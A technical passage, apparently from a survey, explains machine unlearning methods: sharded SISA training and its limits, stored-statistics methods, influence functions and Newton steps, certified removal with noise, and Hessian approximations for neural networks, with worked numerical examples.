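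Rough arithmetic supports their verdict, but storage seems to be the smaller problem. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a hundred checkpoints would cost around $5,200 a month at the price Bourtoule and colleagues quoted. Even several times that would be trivial compared with the cost of training.

Retraining costs much more. If xAI had divided the training of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million, among 20 shards, retraining one shard's model from scratch would still cost about $25 million. Prediction would also cost more, and the individual models would be weaker.

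FlexOlmo, a language model from 2025, shows that sharding has a place at this scale. Its developers assembled it from parts trained separately on different owners' data, and an owner can withdraw the part trained on theirs. This works well when a request covers everything an owner contributed, because removing a part takes much less computation than retraining it. Dukler and colleagues make the same point about dropping the adapter of an isolated shard. Deleting a single document is harder, since the part that learned from it would need retraining. Withdrawal removes only that owner's copy, so a document that another owner also supplied would still influence the model.

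The surveys' conclusion therefore holds for a company that wants to delete scattered documents from a single pretraining corpus. It is less convincing when the data comes from a fairly small number of owners, each of whom would withdraw all their data at once.

### Requests that depend on the model

SISA's proof of exactness treats the forget set as if people had chosen it without knowing where the developer placed the examples. Write $\pi$ for the random placement of the retained examples and $F$ for the forget set. The proof needs

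$$P(\pi\mid F)=P(\pi),$$

which means that knowing who asked for deletion gives no information about where everybody else's data went. This can fail if people look at the model before deciding.

Suppose a developer divides 1,000 people's records between two shards and publishes the model trained on each. A model is often more confident about examples it trained on, so people may be able to work out which shard contains their record. If all 500 people in shard 1 ask for deletion, SISA is left with one empty shard and one that holds the other 500 records. Retraining from scratch on those 500 records would put about 250 in each shard. The surviving model is causally exact in S K and colleagues' sense, because no deleted record contributed to it, but it isn't distributionally exact, because retraining would almost never produce this split.

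*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) calls such requests *adaptive*. The paper gives a constructed case in which SISA's guarantee fails even though users see only the ensemble's combined classifications, as with an ordinary online service. It also shows the failure in experiments on three image datasets, with the individual models made public. People may well ask for deletion because of something the model produced, which would violate the assumption that requests are independent of the model.

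The repair uses differential privacy to limit what anyone can learn about which shard an example is in. The developer adds noise to the ensemble's published outputs, so deletion requests based on those outputs can depend only slightly on the placement. The ordinary guarantee then holds only approximately. In the paper's experiments, the protection worked well beyond the conditions its theorems cover, and accuracy was only modestly lower than SISA's.

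### Fairness and small groups

Splitting the data would probably harm small groups most. One of the datasets that Zhang, Pan and colleagues used contains 45,211 bank customers, of whom only 963 have the rarer label. With a fifth of the data set aside for testing, each of 20 shards would contain about 39 such customers.

Their measurements did not show consistent harm, though. One measure they used was disparate impact, which is the rate at which the model gives a disadvantaged group the favourable outcome divided by the rate for the advantaged group. A value of 1 means equal rates. Before any deletion, using more shards brought the ratio closer to 1 for age in the bank data and for race in the income data, but moved it further from 1 for sex in both the income and reoffending data.

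Zhang, Pan and colleagues then deleted half of one group's records. A version of SISA that had grouped the likely deletions together had the best disparate impact in nine of ten comparisons. They leave the explanation to future work. Equal rates don't mean the model serves a minority well, since it could be wrong about both groups equally often.

The evidence from language models is less favourable. Kadhe and colleagues (2023), cited by Lizzo and Heck, found that sharding can make these models less fair. Their method, FairSISA, adds corrections after training to reduce the bias, of which Qiu and colleagues count three. Whether sharding hurts a particular group seems to depend on the data and the task, so a developer would have to measure the effect in each case.

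### Stored totals instead of shards

Every deletion from a SISA ensemble forces some retraining, however small the shards are. Tavory and colleagues avoid this for most requests by going back to subtraction. Their method, Quantized Sufficient Statistics (QSS), trains a simple base predictor on a random 0.5% of the data. A frozen encoder turns every input into a list of numbers, and the method sorts similar inputs into bins. Each bin stores the number of examples in it and the sum of the base predictor's errors on them, which the model uses to calculate a correction.

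Suppose a bin contains 50 examples whose errors add up to 10. The correction is the average error, 0.2. Deleting an example with an error of 0.6 leaves a total of 9.4 over 49 examples, so the correction becomes 0.192.

QSS uses several layers of bins, and each layer corrects the errors that the previous ones left. Totals in the second layer therefore depend on averages in the first, much as later training steps in a neural network depend on earlier ones. Here the dependence is simple enough to handle. Let $T_j$ be the sum of the base predictor's errors in second-layer bin $j$, $N_{ij}$ the number of examples that are also in first-layer bin $i$, and $\mu_i$ that bin's average correction. The error left for the second layer to correct is

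$$S_j=T_j-\sum_i N_{ij}\mu_i.$$

After a deletion, the developer updates the stored counts and totals and recomputes each layer in turn, without going back to the examples. The developer needs to do a full rebuild only when asked to delete an example that trained the base predictor, which happens in about one request in 200. Tavory and colleagues assume that the identity of these examples stays secret, because an attacker who knew it could force a rebuild with every request.

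The more accurate version, QSS-L, was more accurate than SISA or within two percentage points of it on 11 of 15 datasets. On the tasks with few classes, its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter than SISA's. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, QSS-L was 15.6 points less accurate than SISA.

But QSS-L deletes only an example's label. The input still influences how the bins are defined, which would not satisfy somebody who wanted their photograph removed. A second version, QSS-E, defines the bins without any deletable examples and so removes the input too, but its accuracy was typically about five points lower than QSS-L's. SISA removes both input and label, so comparing it with QSS-L favours QSS.

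Beyond the five shards of their main comparison, Tavory and colleagues also measured SISA with 50 and 200. The table gives its accuracy and the time to retrain one shard on census records (Adult), forest types (Covertype) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2):

| Shards | Adult | Covertype | SST-2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 83.30%, 6.1 ms | 71.99%, 3,379 ms | 80.73%, 194.7 ms |
| 50 | 83.32%, 2.2 ms | 71.46%, 160 ms | 79.82%, 105 ms |
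| 200 | 81.91%, 1.2 ms | 70.60%, 25.6 ms | 78.56%, 3.5 ms |

Increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points and made retraining 132 times faster on Covertype and 56 times faster on SST-2. Bourtoule and colleagues found a much larger loss when they went beyond 20 shards. The difference is probably because the ensemble members here are small models that work on features from a frozen encoder or a pretrained set of trees, so each has less to learn from its own shard.

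These results weaken the case for QSS on some tasks. In the main comparison, QSS-L took an expected 4.3 seconds per deletion on Covertype and 0.3 seconds on SST-2, while five-shard SISA took 98.7 and 1.2 seconds. These SISA times are longer than those in the table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. But if they fell in the same proportion as the table's times when SISA used 200 shards, SISA would take about 0.75 seconds on Covertype and 0.02 seconds on SST-2, less than QSS-L on both.

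Tavory and colleagues also tried a simpler exact method, ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With the inputs in a matrix $X$, the labels in $Y$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights are

$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

To delete an example with input $x$ and label $y$, the developer subtracts $xx^\top$ from $X^\top X$ and $xy^\top$ from $X^\top Y$, then updates the solution. On a dataset of news articles on four topics, ridge regression was 89.5% accurate and QSS-L was 89.9% accurate. On SST-2, the figures were 83.7% and 85.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a linear model is accurate enough, a developer can therefore delete examples exactly without shards or bins.

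## Influence-based updates for convex models

Ridge regression allows exact deletion because a formula turns its stored totals directly into weights. Few models have such a formula. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, has none, so the developer has to find its weights by gradual adjustment. However, its loss is *convex*, which means roughly bowl-shaped. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, and training that runs for long enough ends there wherever it starts. Retraining without the forget set therefore leads to one definite set of weights, which the developer can estimate by calculating how far the lowest point moves when the forget set is removed.

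### One step towards the new minimum

Write $\hat w$ for the trained weights and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. At the lowest point the loss has no slope in any direction, so the gradients of all the examples cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)=0.$$

Without the forget set $F$, the remaining gradients no longer cancel. Their sum must be the opposite of what the forget set contributed:

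$$\sum_{i\notin F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)=-\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w).$$

The developer can thus calculate the slope of the retain set's loss from the forget set alone. To know how far to move, the developer also needs the curvature. The *Hessian*, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the gradient changes as each weight changes. A *Newton step* assumes that this curvature is the same everywhere and jumps to the point where the gradient would then reach zero:

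$$w_{\text{Newton}}=\hat w+H_{-F}^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w),\qquad H_{-F}=\sum_{i\notin F}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat w).$$

The *influence function*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, starts from a different question. Suppose the developer multiplies the loss on example $i$ by a factor $\omega_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training, and lowers that factor slightly. Differentiating the condition that the gradients cancel shows how fast the minimum moves:

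$$\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)+H\frac{d\hat w}{d\omega_i}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat w}{d\omega_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w).$$

Extending this rate all the way from $\omega_i=1$ to $\omega_i=0$ gives the estimate

$$w_{\text{influence}}=\hat w+H^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w).$$

The formula is the same as for the Newton step, except that $H$ is the Hessian computed on the full data, including the examples to be removed.

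A mean is the simplest case. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2, which is the $w$ that minimises the sum of the losses $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ over the five values of $z$. Suppose the developer deletes one 10 as an error and keeps the other, which may also be an error. Retraining on the four remaining values gives a mean of $16/4=4$. At the original mean, the deleted value's gradient is $5.2-10=-4.8$, and each value contributes 1 to the curvature. The Newton step divides this gradient by the retain set's curvature of 4 and gives $5.2-1.2=4$, which matches retraining exactly. The influence function divides it by the full dataset's curvature of 5 and gives $5.2-0.96=4.24$.

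The influence function's estimate is a fifth too small because the deleted number supplied a fifth of the curvature. Statisticians call this share the example's *leverage*, $h$. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each example's influence by $1-h$, which here turns 0.96 into 1.2, the Newton step.

The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose a regression has a weight for a rare word that occurs in only one training example, whose target value is 1. Training minimises $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+0.05w^2$, where the second term is the penalty, and sets the weight to 0.909. Without the example, only the penalty would remain and the weight would be 0. The Newton step gives 0, but the influence function gives 0.826, so the influence update removes only 9% of the example's effect.

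Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same tendency in real data when they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from logistic regression models of images, text and sound. The influence function typically underestimated the resulting change, while the Newton step and the rescaled influence function came close. They also added a picture of a car labeled "truck" to a training set, and the influence function again underestimated the effect of removing it.

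Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors grow for logistic regression on idealised data. With $k$ random deletions, $d$ weights and $n$ examples, the Newton step's average error is of order $kd/n^2$ if $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt n$. When there are many more weights than deletions, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. With a hundred times as many weights as deletions, the influence function's error would be about ten times the Newton step's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

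The influence function remains popular because it can reuse one inverted Hessian for any number of hypothetical deletions, whereas each new forget set needs its own Newton step. This reuse helps researchers who want to rank thousands of examples by their effect, but it matters less in unlearning, where the developer handles only the deletions actually requested.

### What a single step leaves behind

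The Newton step was exact for the mean because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, but in logistic regression the curvature depends on the weights. Consider a model with one weight $w$ that puts the chance of heads at $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training on ten tosses with six heads gives $w=0.4055$, which corresponds to 60%. If the developer deletes one head, retraining on the other nine tosses gives $w=0.2231$. One Newton step gives 0.2203, and the influence function gives 0.2388. A second Newton step reduces the error to less than one millionth.

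Each step roughly squares the error. For smooth convex losses, *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) bounds the error after $K$ steps at order $(m/n)^{2^K}$, up to logarithmic factors, when $m$ of $n$ training points are deleted. When 1% of the data is deleted, this term is $10^{-4}$ after one step and $10^{-8}$ after two.

Deletions in a long sequence can need more steps, because each starts from weights that are already slightly wrong. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that one to three steps per deletion are enough, depending on how strict the guarantee is, and that fewer would not be enough in the worst case.

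The developer can check the result without retraining the model. The gradient of the loss on the retain set is zero at the true minimum, so any gradient left after the update is a sign of error. In the coin example, the remaining gradient is −0.0064.

### Why close weights can give away a deletion

A small error may be harmless for predictions but still reveal what the developer deleted. Suppose an approximate method lowers the rare word's weight from 0.909 to 0.001. The model now behaves nearly the same as the retrained one. But training without the example would have left the weight at exactly 0, so anyone who inspects the model can tell that some training example contained the word.

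Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use an example of this kind to argue that closeness of weights is the wrong standard. They ask for a model that an observer can't reliably distinguish from a retrained one, which requires some randomness to cover the error. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training set, $x$ the deleted example and $M$ the removal procedure. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-*certified removal* if, for every set $\mathcal T$ of possible models,

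$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in\mathcal T\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in\mathcal T\big)+\delta,$$

and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which the probabilities can differ, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact.

Certified removal limits how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one, but the limit is looser than the word "certified" may suggest. In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, so an outcome with a 10% probability after retraining could have a probability of up to 27% after removal. Leaving $\delta$ aside, an observer who began with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained could become at most 73% sure.

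Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training itself, so the outputs of $A$ on any two datasets that differ in one example must be hard to tell apart. A model trained this way satisfies certified removal even if the developer does nothing to remove an example. Certified removal does not imply differential privacy, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example, exposes its data completely, yet the developer can remove an example perfectly by erasing it. Guo and colleagues describe certified removal as a middle course between retraining and differential privacy, which often reduces accuracy substantially.

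### Hiding the leftover gradient

Their method uses a Newton step with the retain set's Hessian, although they call it an influence function. Before training, the developer also draws a random vector $b$, keeps it secret and adds it to the loss as a linear term:

$$L_b(w;D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w^\top x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2+b^\top w.$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. At an exact minimum, the full gradient is zero, so the gradient of everything except the random term equals $-b$. If the Newton step leaves a full gradient of $u$, the gradient without the random term is $u-b$. Retraining would have produced exactly these weights if the random vector had been $b-u$ instead of $b$. When $b$ is typically much larger than $u$, $b$ and $b-u$ are almost equally likely draws, and an observer can't tell which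 one the developer drew.

The developer therefore needs a limit on the size of $u$. For one deletion, Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert\nabla L(w^-;D')\rVert_2\le\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}.$$

In this formula, $w^-$ denotes the weights after the Newton step, $D'$ is the retain set and $n$ is the number of examples before the deletion. $C$ is the maximum length of the gradient of any example's loss, and $\gamma$ is the maximum rate at which the second derivative of the loss can change. The inputs must be scaled to a length of at most 1. For squared error, $\gamma$ is zero, so the Newton step leaves no residual and the method needs no noise.

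For logistic regression, $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$, so the bound becomes $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With a million examples and $\lambda=0.01$, the bound is about 0.01. Reducing the penalty $\lambda$ by a factor of ten makes the bound a hundred times larger.

### A budget that deletions use up

The leftover gradients of successive deletions add up, but the noise stays as it was at training. If each component of $b$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the guarantee holds as long as the total leftover is no more than

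$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}.$$

After each deletion, the developer adds the bound on the new leftover to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the developer must retrain from scratch on the remaining data with a new random vector. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the budget is about $0.23\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$ and a bound of 0.01 per deletion, as in the example above, the developer must retrain after 22 deletions out of a million examples.

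To avoid this, Guo and colleagues calculate a second bound from the actual data and update size. On handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, so the same amount of noise allowed far more deletions before retraining. The true residual was much smaller still, so the method requires retraining long before it is necessary.

Removing some examples uses up more of the budget than removing others. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits changed the weights most, and removing typical ones changed them least. Mislabelled and poisoned examples are often atypical too, so removing them may use up more of the budget than removing the same number of typical examples.

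Removing examples in batches saves computation but can weaken the guarantee. The worst-case bound for $m$ examples removed together is about $m^2$ times the bound for one, because the developer calculates the Hessian only once. Removing ten examples in one batch could therefore use up about ten times as much of the budget as removing them separately. In the experiment on digits, the data-dependent bound grew roughly in proportion to the number of deletions, whether they were batched or separate.

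### What the experiments gained and lost

These are the times that Guo and colleagues measured in 2020:

| Task | Retraining | One removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Telling 3s from 8s (MNIST) | 15.6 s | 0.04 s |
| Recognising types of scene (LSUN) | 124 s | 0.48 s |
| Judging film reviews (SST) | 61.5 s | 0.07 s |

In the experiments on scenes and film reviews, removal changed only the linear classifiers on top of feature networks trained on public data, so this method has the same limit as sharding on a frozen base.

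On LSUN, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in a model that could support more than 10,000 removals from a million photographs. The error rate therefore rose by nearly half, though Guo and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small. The model is less accurate from the start, even if nobody ever requests a removal, because the noise and the stronger penalty are part of training.

The time saved depends on how quickly each deletion has to take effect. At 0.48 seconds each, 10,000 separate removals take 80 minutes, whereas retraining once for all of them takes about two minutes. The Newton step is worthwhile here only if the owner can't let requests accumulate.

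If no suitable public data exists, the developer can train the feature network on private data with differential privacy and use certified removal for the final layer. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the values for the two parts, and so is the total $\delta$. On photographs of house numbers, with a strict total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, this combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

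A Hessian for $d$ weights has $d^2$ entries. With $n$ examples, forming it takes on the order of $d^2n$ operations and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$. For 2,048 weights and a million examples, that is about 4 trillion operations to form the matrix and 9 billion to invert it. The Hessian can be formed before any deletion request arrives. But the ResNet-18 image network, with 11.2 million weights, would have a Hessian of 125 trillion entries, or about 500 terabytes at four bytes each, so neural networks need cruder approximations.

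### How many deletions a guarantee can support

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, removed the need to keep the training data. In their method, the developer stores the Hessian at the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the forget set's contribution to get the retain set's Hessian at the same weights, then takes a Newton step. Storage depends on the number of weights, not the number of examples. The method handles only one batch of deletions, because the step moves the weights away from the point where the developer computed the stored Hessian.

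Sekhari and colleagues also add the noise after the Newton step, so the original model loses no accuracy. This changes the definition, which now compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure with an empty forget set and so also contains noise. The guarantee hides what the developer deleted, but an observer could still distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without noise.

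Suppose that the loss on every example has a slope of at most $L$, a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction and a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most $M$. After $m$ deletions, the distance between the Newton step and the retrained weights is at most

$$\frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3n^2}.$$

The noise has to be proportional to this distance. Sekhari and colleagues define the *deletion capacity* as the largest number of deletions $m$ for which the expected test loss stays within 0.01 of the best achievable, even for the worst choice of examples to delete. Noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $s\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, the developer needs $\sqrt d\,m^2/n^2$ to stay small, which allows about $n/d^{1/4}$ deletions. Differential privacy must cover the whole effect of the deleted examples, not just the error of the Newton step, so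 its noise is proportional to $m/n$ and it allows only about $n/d^{1/2}$ deletions. For a model with 10,000 weights, the developer could delete about a tenth of the data with the Newton step and about a hundredth with differential privacy.

*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) determined the exact capacity of the methods based on differential privacy. Sekhari and colleagues had left open whether another method could do better than $n/d^{1/4}$. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) showed that a method based on gradient descent could, with a capacity that does not shrink as the number of weights grows. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) extended approximate removal to non-smooth penalties.

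No method, including exact retraining, can support the deletion of nearly all the data. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a fair coin gave 500 heads, and people ask for 200 heads to be deleted. Retraining on the remaining 800 tosses estimates the probability of heads as 300/800, or 37.5%, and a perfect unlearning method must reproduce that estimate. Sekhari and colleagues use a similar case to show that a model can fit the retained data perfectly and still perform badly on new data if the deletions were selective.

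### Models with as many weights as examples

The bound of Sekhari and colleagues assumes that each example's loss curves upwards in every direction. In ridge regression, a single example's squared error curves in only one direction, so the curvature in every other direction has to come from the example's share of the penalty. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that this share shrinks towards zero as the data grows, so the guarantee fails when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples.

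Two papers from overlapping teams analysed such models and seem to disagree. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found that one Newton step is too inaccurate even for a single deletion, but that two are enough. Pandey and colleagues found that one step is enough.

The difference comes from the guarantee. Zou and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero, so the ratio of probabilities must stay within its limit for every possible set of models. To hide an error of length $r$ in $d$ weights, they need noise of length about $dr/\varepsilon$. Pandey and colleagues require only that distinguishing the unlearned model from the retrained one be at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are $\varepsilon$ standard deviations apart. Gaussian noise of length about $\sqrt d\,r/\varepsilon$ is enough for this, which is a hundred times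 less for 10,000 weights. The stricter guarantee requires the second Newton step to shrink the error enough that the larger noise does no harm.

Both results cover only small numbers of deletions. Pandey and colleagues require the number of deletions to grow more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million examples.

### Unlearning without the original data

A developer may have only the model and the forget set, perhaps because another company trained the model or because the rest of the data has been destroyed. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that this can make accurate unlearning impossible, since different datasets may produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, if the model is a mean of 5.2, deleting a 10 changes it to 4 if there were five numbers, but to 4.67 if there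 were ten. The stored Hessian would resolve the ambiguity, because for a mean it is the count.

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, consider a developer who did not store the Hessian but has other data of a similar kind. The gradient is no obstacle, since it depends only on the forget set. For the curvature, they calculate the average Hessian $H_s$ of the surrogate data and subtract that of the forget set, $H_F$:

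$$\hat H=\frac{nH_s-mH_F}{n-m}.$$

After a Newton step with this matrix, the developer adds enough noise to cover two errors. One is the ordinary error of the step. The other comes from using the wrong data, and it depends on the *total variation distance* $\mathrm{TV}$ between the two sources, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. When the surrogate dataset is as large as the original and the forget set is small, the bound on this second error is approximately

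$$\frac{2\beta m}{\alpha^2 n}\,\mathrm{TV}\,\lVert g_F\rVert_2,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss and $g_F$ is the forget set's average gradient. This error is proportional to $m/n$, whereas the ordinary one is proportional to $m^2/n^2$. When the developer deletes 0.1% of the data, the first ratio is a thousandth and the second a millionth. Unless the surrogate data is an extremely close match, most of the noise therefore goes to cover the mismatch, and the method loses much of its advantage over differential privacy.

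Basaran and colleagues trained models on one collection of handwritten digits and used another, from the US Postal Service, as the surrogate, then swapped the two. In both cases, test accuracy was within a percentage point of what the same update achieved with the original data.

The guarantee is less well supported, because calculating the distance between the two sources requires data the developer no longer has. Basaran and colleagues estimate it by generating artificial inputs from the trained model and comparing them with the surrogate data. They also tune the constants that describe the loss, such as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, instead of deriving them. They acknowledge that both choices may weaken the certification. If the estimated distance is too small, the developer adds too little noise, and nobody can detect the mistake without the original data.

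## Influence-based updates for neural networks

A developer can write down the same Newton step for a neural network, but most of the reasoning behind it no longer holds. A network's loss isn't convex and has many minima. Retraining from new random weights may end at one far from the present weights, so there is no single minimum whose movement the developer could calculate.

The convex derivation also relied on training having reached a minimum, where the gradients of all the examples cancel. Developers usually stop training a network earlier, often because further training would make it worse on new data. If $r$ is the gradient left over when training stops, then

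$$\sum_{i\notin F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)=r-\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w).$$

Unlike a step based only on the forget set's gradient, a step based on the retain set's actual gradient includes $r$, so it continues training the network as well as removing the forget set.

A Newton step divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which is given by the Hessian. Networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so a tiny error in the gradient can become a huge change in the weights. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest curvature of a CIFAR-10 model was about 19 trillion times the smallest. Solving equations with such a matrix can lose about 13 of the 16 digits of precision that computers normally carry. The curvature may also be negative in some directions, and there the Newton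 step moves toward a maximum of the loss instead of a minimum.

The matrix is also too large to store for most networks, so practical methods replace it with smaller, better-behaved approximations, all of which omit some of its information.

### Substitutes for the Hessian

A Newton step doesn't need the Hessian itself, only the result of multiplying its inverse by a gradient. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ is easy, because the product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

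$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\hat w+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\hat w)}{\epsilon}.$$

This takes about as much computing as a few ordinary gradients and never forms the matrix. An *iterative solver* then uses many such products to find the $x$ for which $Hx=g$. One simple solver starts from $x_0=g$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1}=g+x_t-Hx_t.$$

With a single weight, a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the iteration produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. With a curvature of 0.001 it would need thousands of repetitions, and with a negative curvature the numbers would grow without limit.

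Every repetition needs a pass over the data, so developers usually estimate the products from small batches. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) object in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that such an estimate protects the model's behaviour only on the sampled part of the retain set.

The usual remedy for flat directions is *damping*, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the gradient is 0.01 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. The undamped step has length 100, but damping of 0.01 shortens it to 0.99. In a direction with curvature 1, the same damping shortens the step by only 1%. In the CIFAR-10 model that Thakur and colleagues examined, this damping reduced the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest to about 50,000.

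Damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. It makes the calculation stable, but if retraining would have moved the weights a long way in a flat direction, the damped step will be too short. Damping removes negative curvature only if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of that curvature.

The *Gauss-Newton matrix* avoids negative curvature altogether. Write $z$ for the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, $J$ for the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, and $H_z$ for the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian is then the sum of two terms:

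$$H=\mathbb E\left[J^\top H_zJ\right]+\mathbb E\left[\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}\nabla^2z_k\right].$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps only $\mathbb E[J^\top H_zJ]$, which treats the outputs as linear in the weights. $G$ has no negative curvature because the usual losses are convex in the outputs. The discarded term depends on the network's errors, so it matters less when the network fits its data well.

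A toy network has one weight $w$, an output of $w^2$, a target of 1 and a loss of $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2$. At $w=0.55$, the true curvature is −0.185, and a Newton step moves the weight to −3.60. The Gauss-Newton curvature is 1.21, and a Gauss-Newton step moves the weight to 1.18, close to a minimum at 1.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so the developer still has to compress it. A *diagonal* approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights interact. For a model that predicts probabilities, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the *Fisher information matrix*. Its diagonal is the average squared gradient for each weight, computed with labels drawn from the model's predictions. Many methods use the real labels instead, which is less accurate.

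A diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights, so it can badly underestimate damage. Suppose 100 weights affect the output only through their sum. Moving them all by the same amount in the same direction changes the retain set's loss 100 times as much as the approximation predicts. If half move up and half move down by that amount, the loss doesn't change, but the approximation predicts the same damage as before.

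In *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Kudelya and Shirnin (2025) used a diagonal estimate to unlearn text from a language model with seven billion weights. They divided the forget set's gradient by the retain set's average squared gradient plus damping, so the weights that mattered most to the retained data moved least. Their best entry scored 48.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, above the competition's minimum of 37.1%. But it scored 0.0 on a test of whether an attacker could tell which examples the model had trained on, where higher is better. They also added a second stage of training and did not test the stages separately, so these scores can't be attributed to the diagonal estimate alone.

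*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, keeps interactions within each layer of the network and ignores those between layers. A layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $s=Wa$. The gradient for each weight is therefore the product of one entry of $a$ and one entry of $\mathcal Ds$, the gradient with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $\mathcal Ds$ are independent, so that

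$$G_W\approx\mathbb E\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb E\left[\mathcal Ds\,\mathcal Ds^\top\right].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. The developer can invert the product by inverting just the two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have 281 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 33.6 million, twice the number of weights in the layer.

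A refinement called EK-FAC uses another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvatures and stores one more number per weight. McKinney and colleagues found that its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights in language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Earlier researchers had applied it to a model with 52 billion.

### A dispute over what the estimates measure

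*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared influence estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out and retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy also varied with the network's width, the strength of the penalty on large weights and the test example. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that an influence update approximates retraining.

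In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agreed that the estimates often fail to match leave-one-out retraining, and traced the mismatch to five sources: starting at the trained weights, damping, unfinished training, treating the network as linear, and solver error. But they found that the estimates are often a good approximation of a different result, in which the weights stay close to the current ones and the loss on one example rises while the predictions on the training data stay much the same.

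Formally, to remove example $p$, this means finding the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(w,\hat w)-\frac1n\ell_p(w)+\frac\lambda2\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i(w,\hat w)$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved. Nothing here requires the original training to have reached a minimum.

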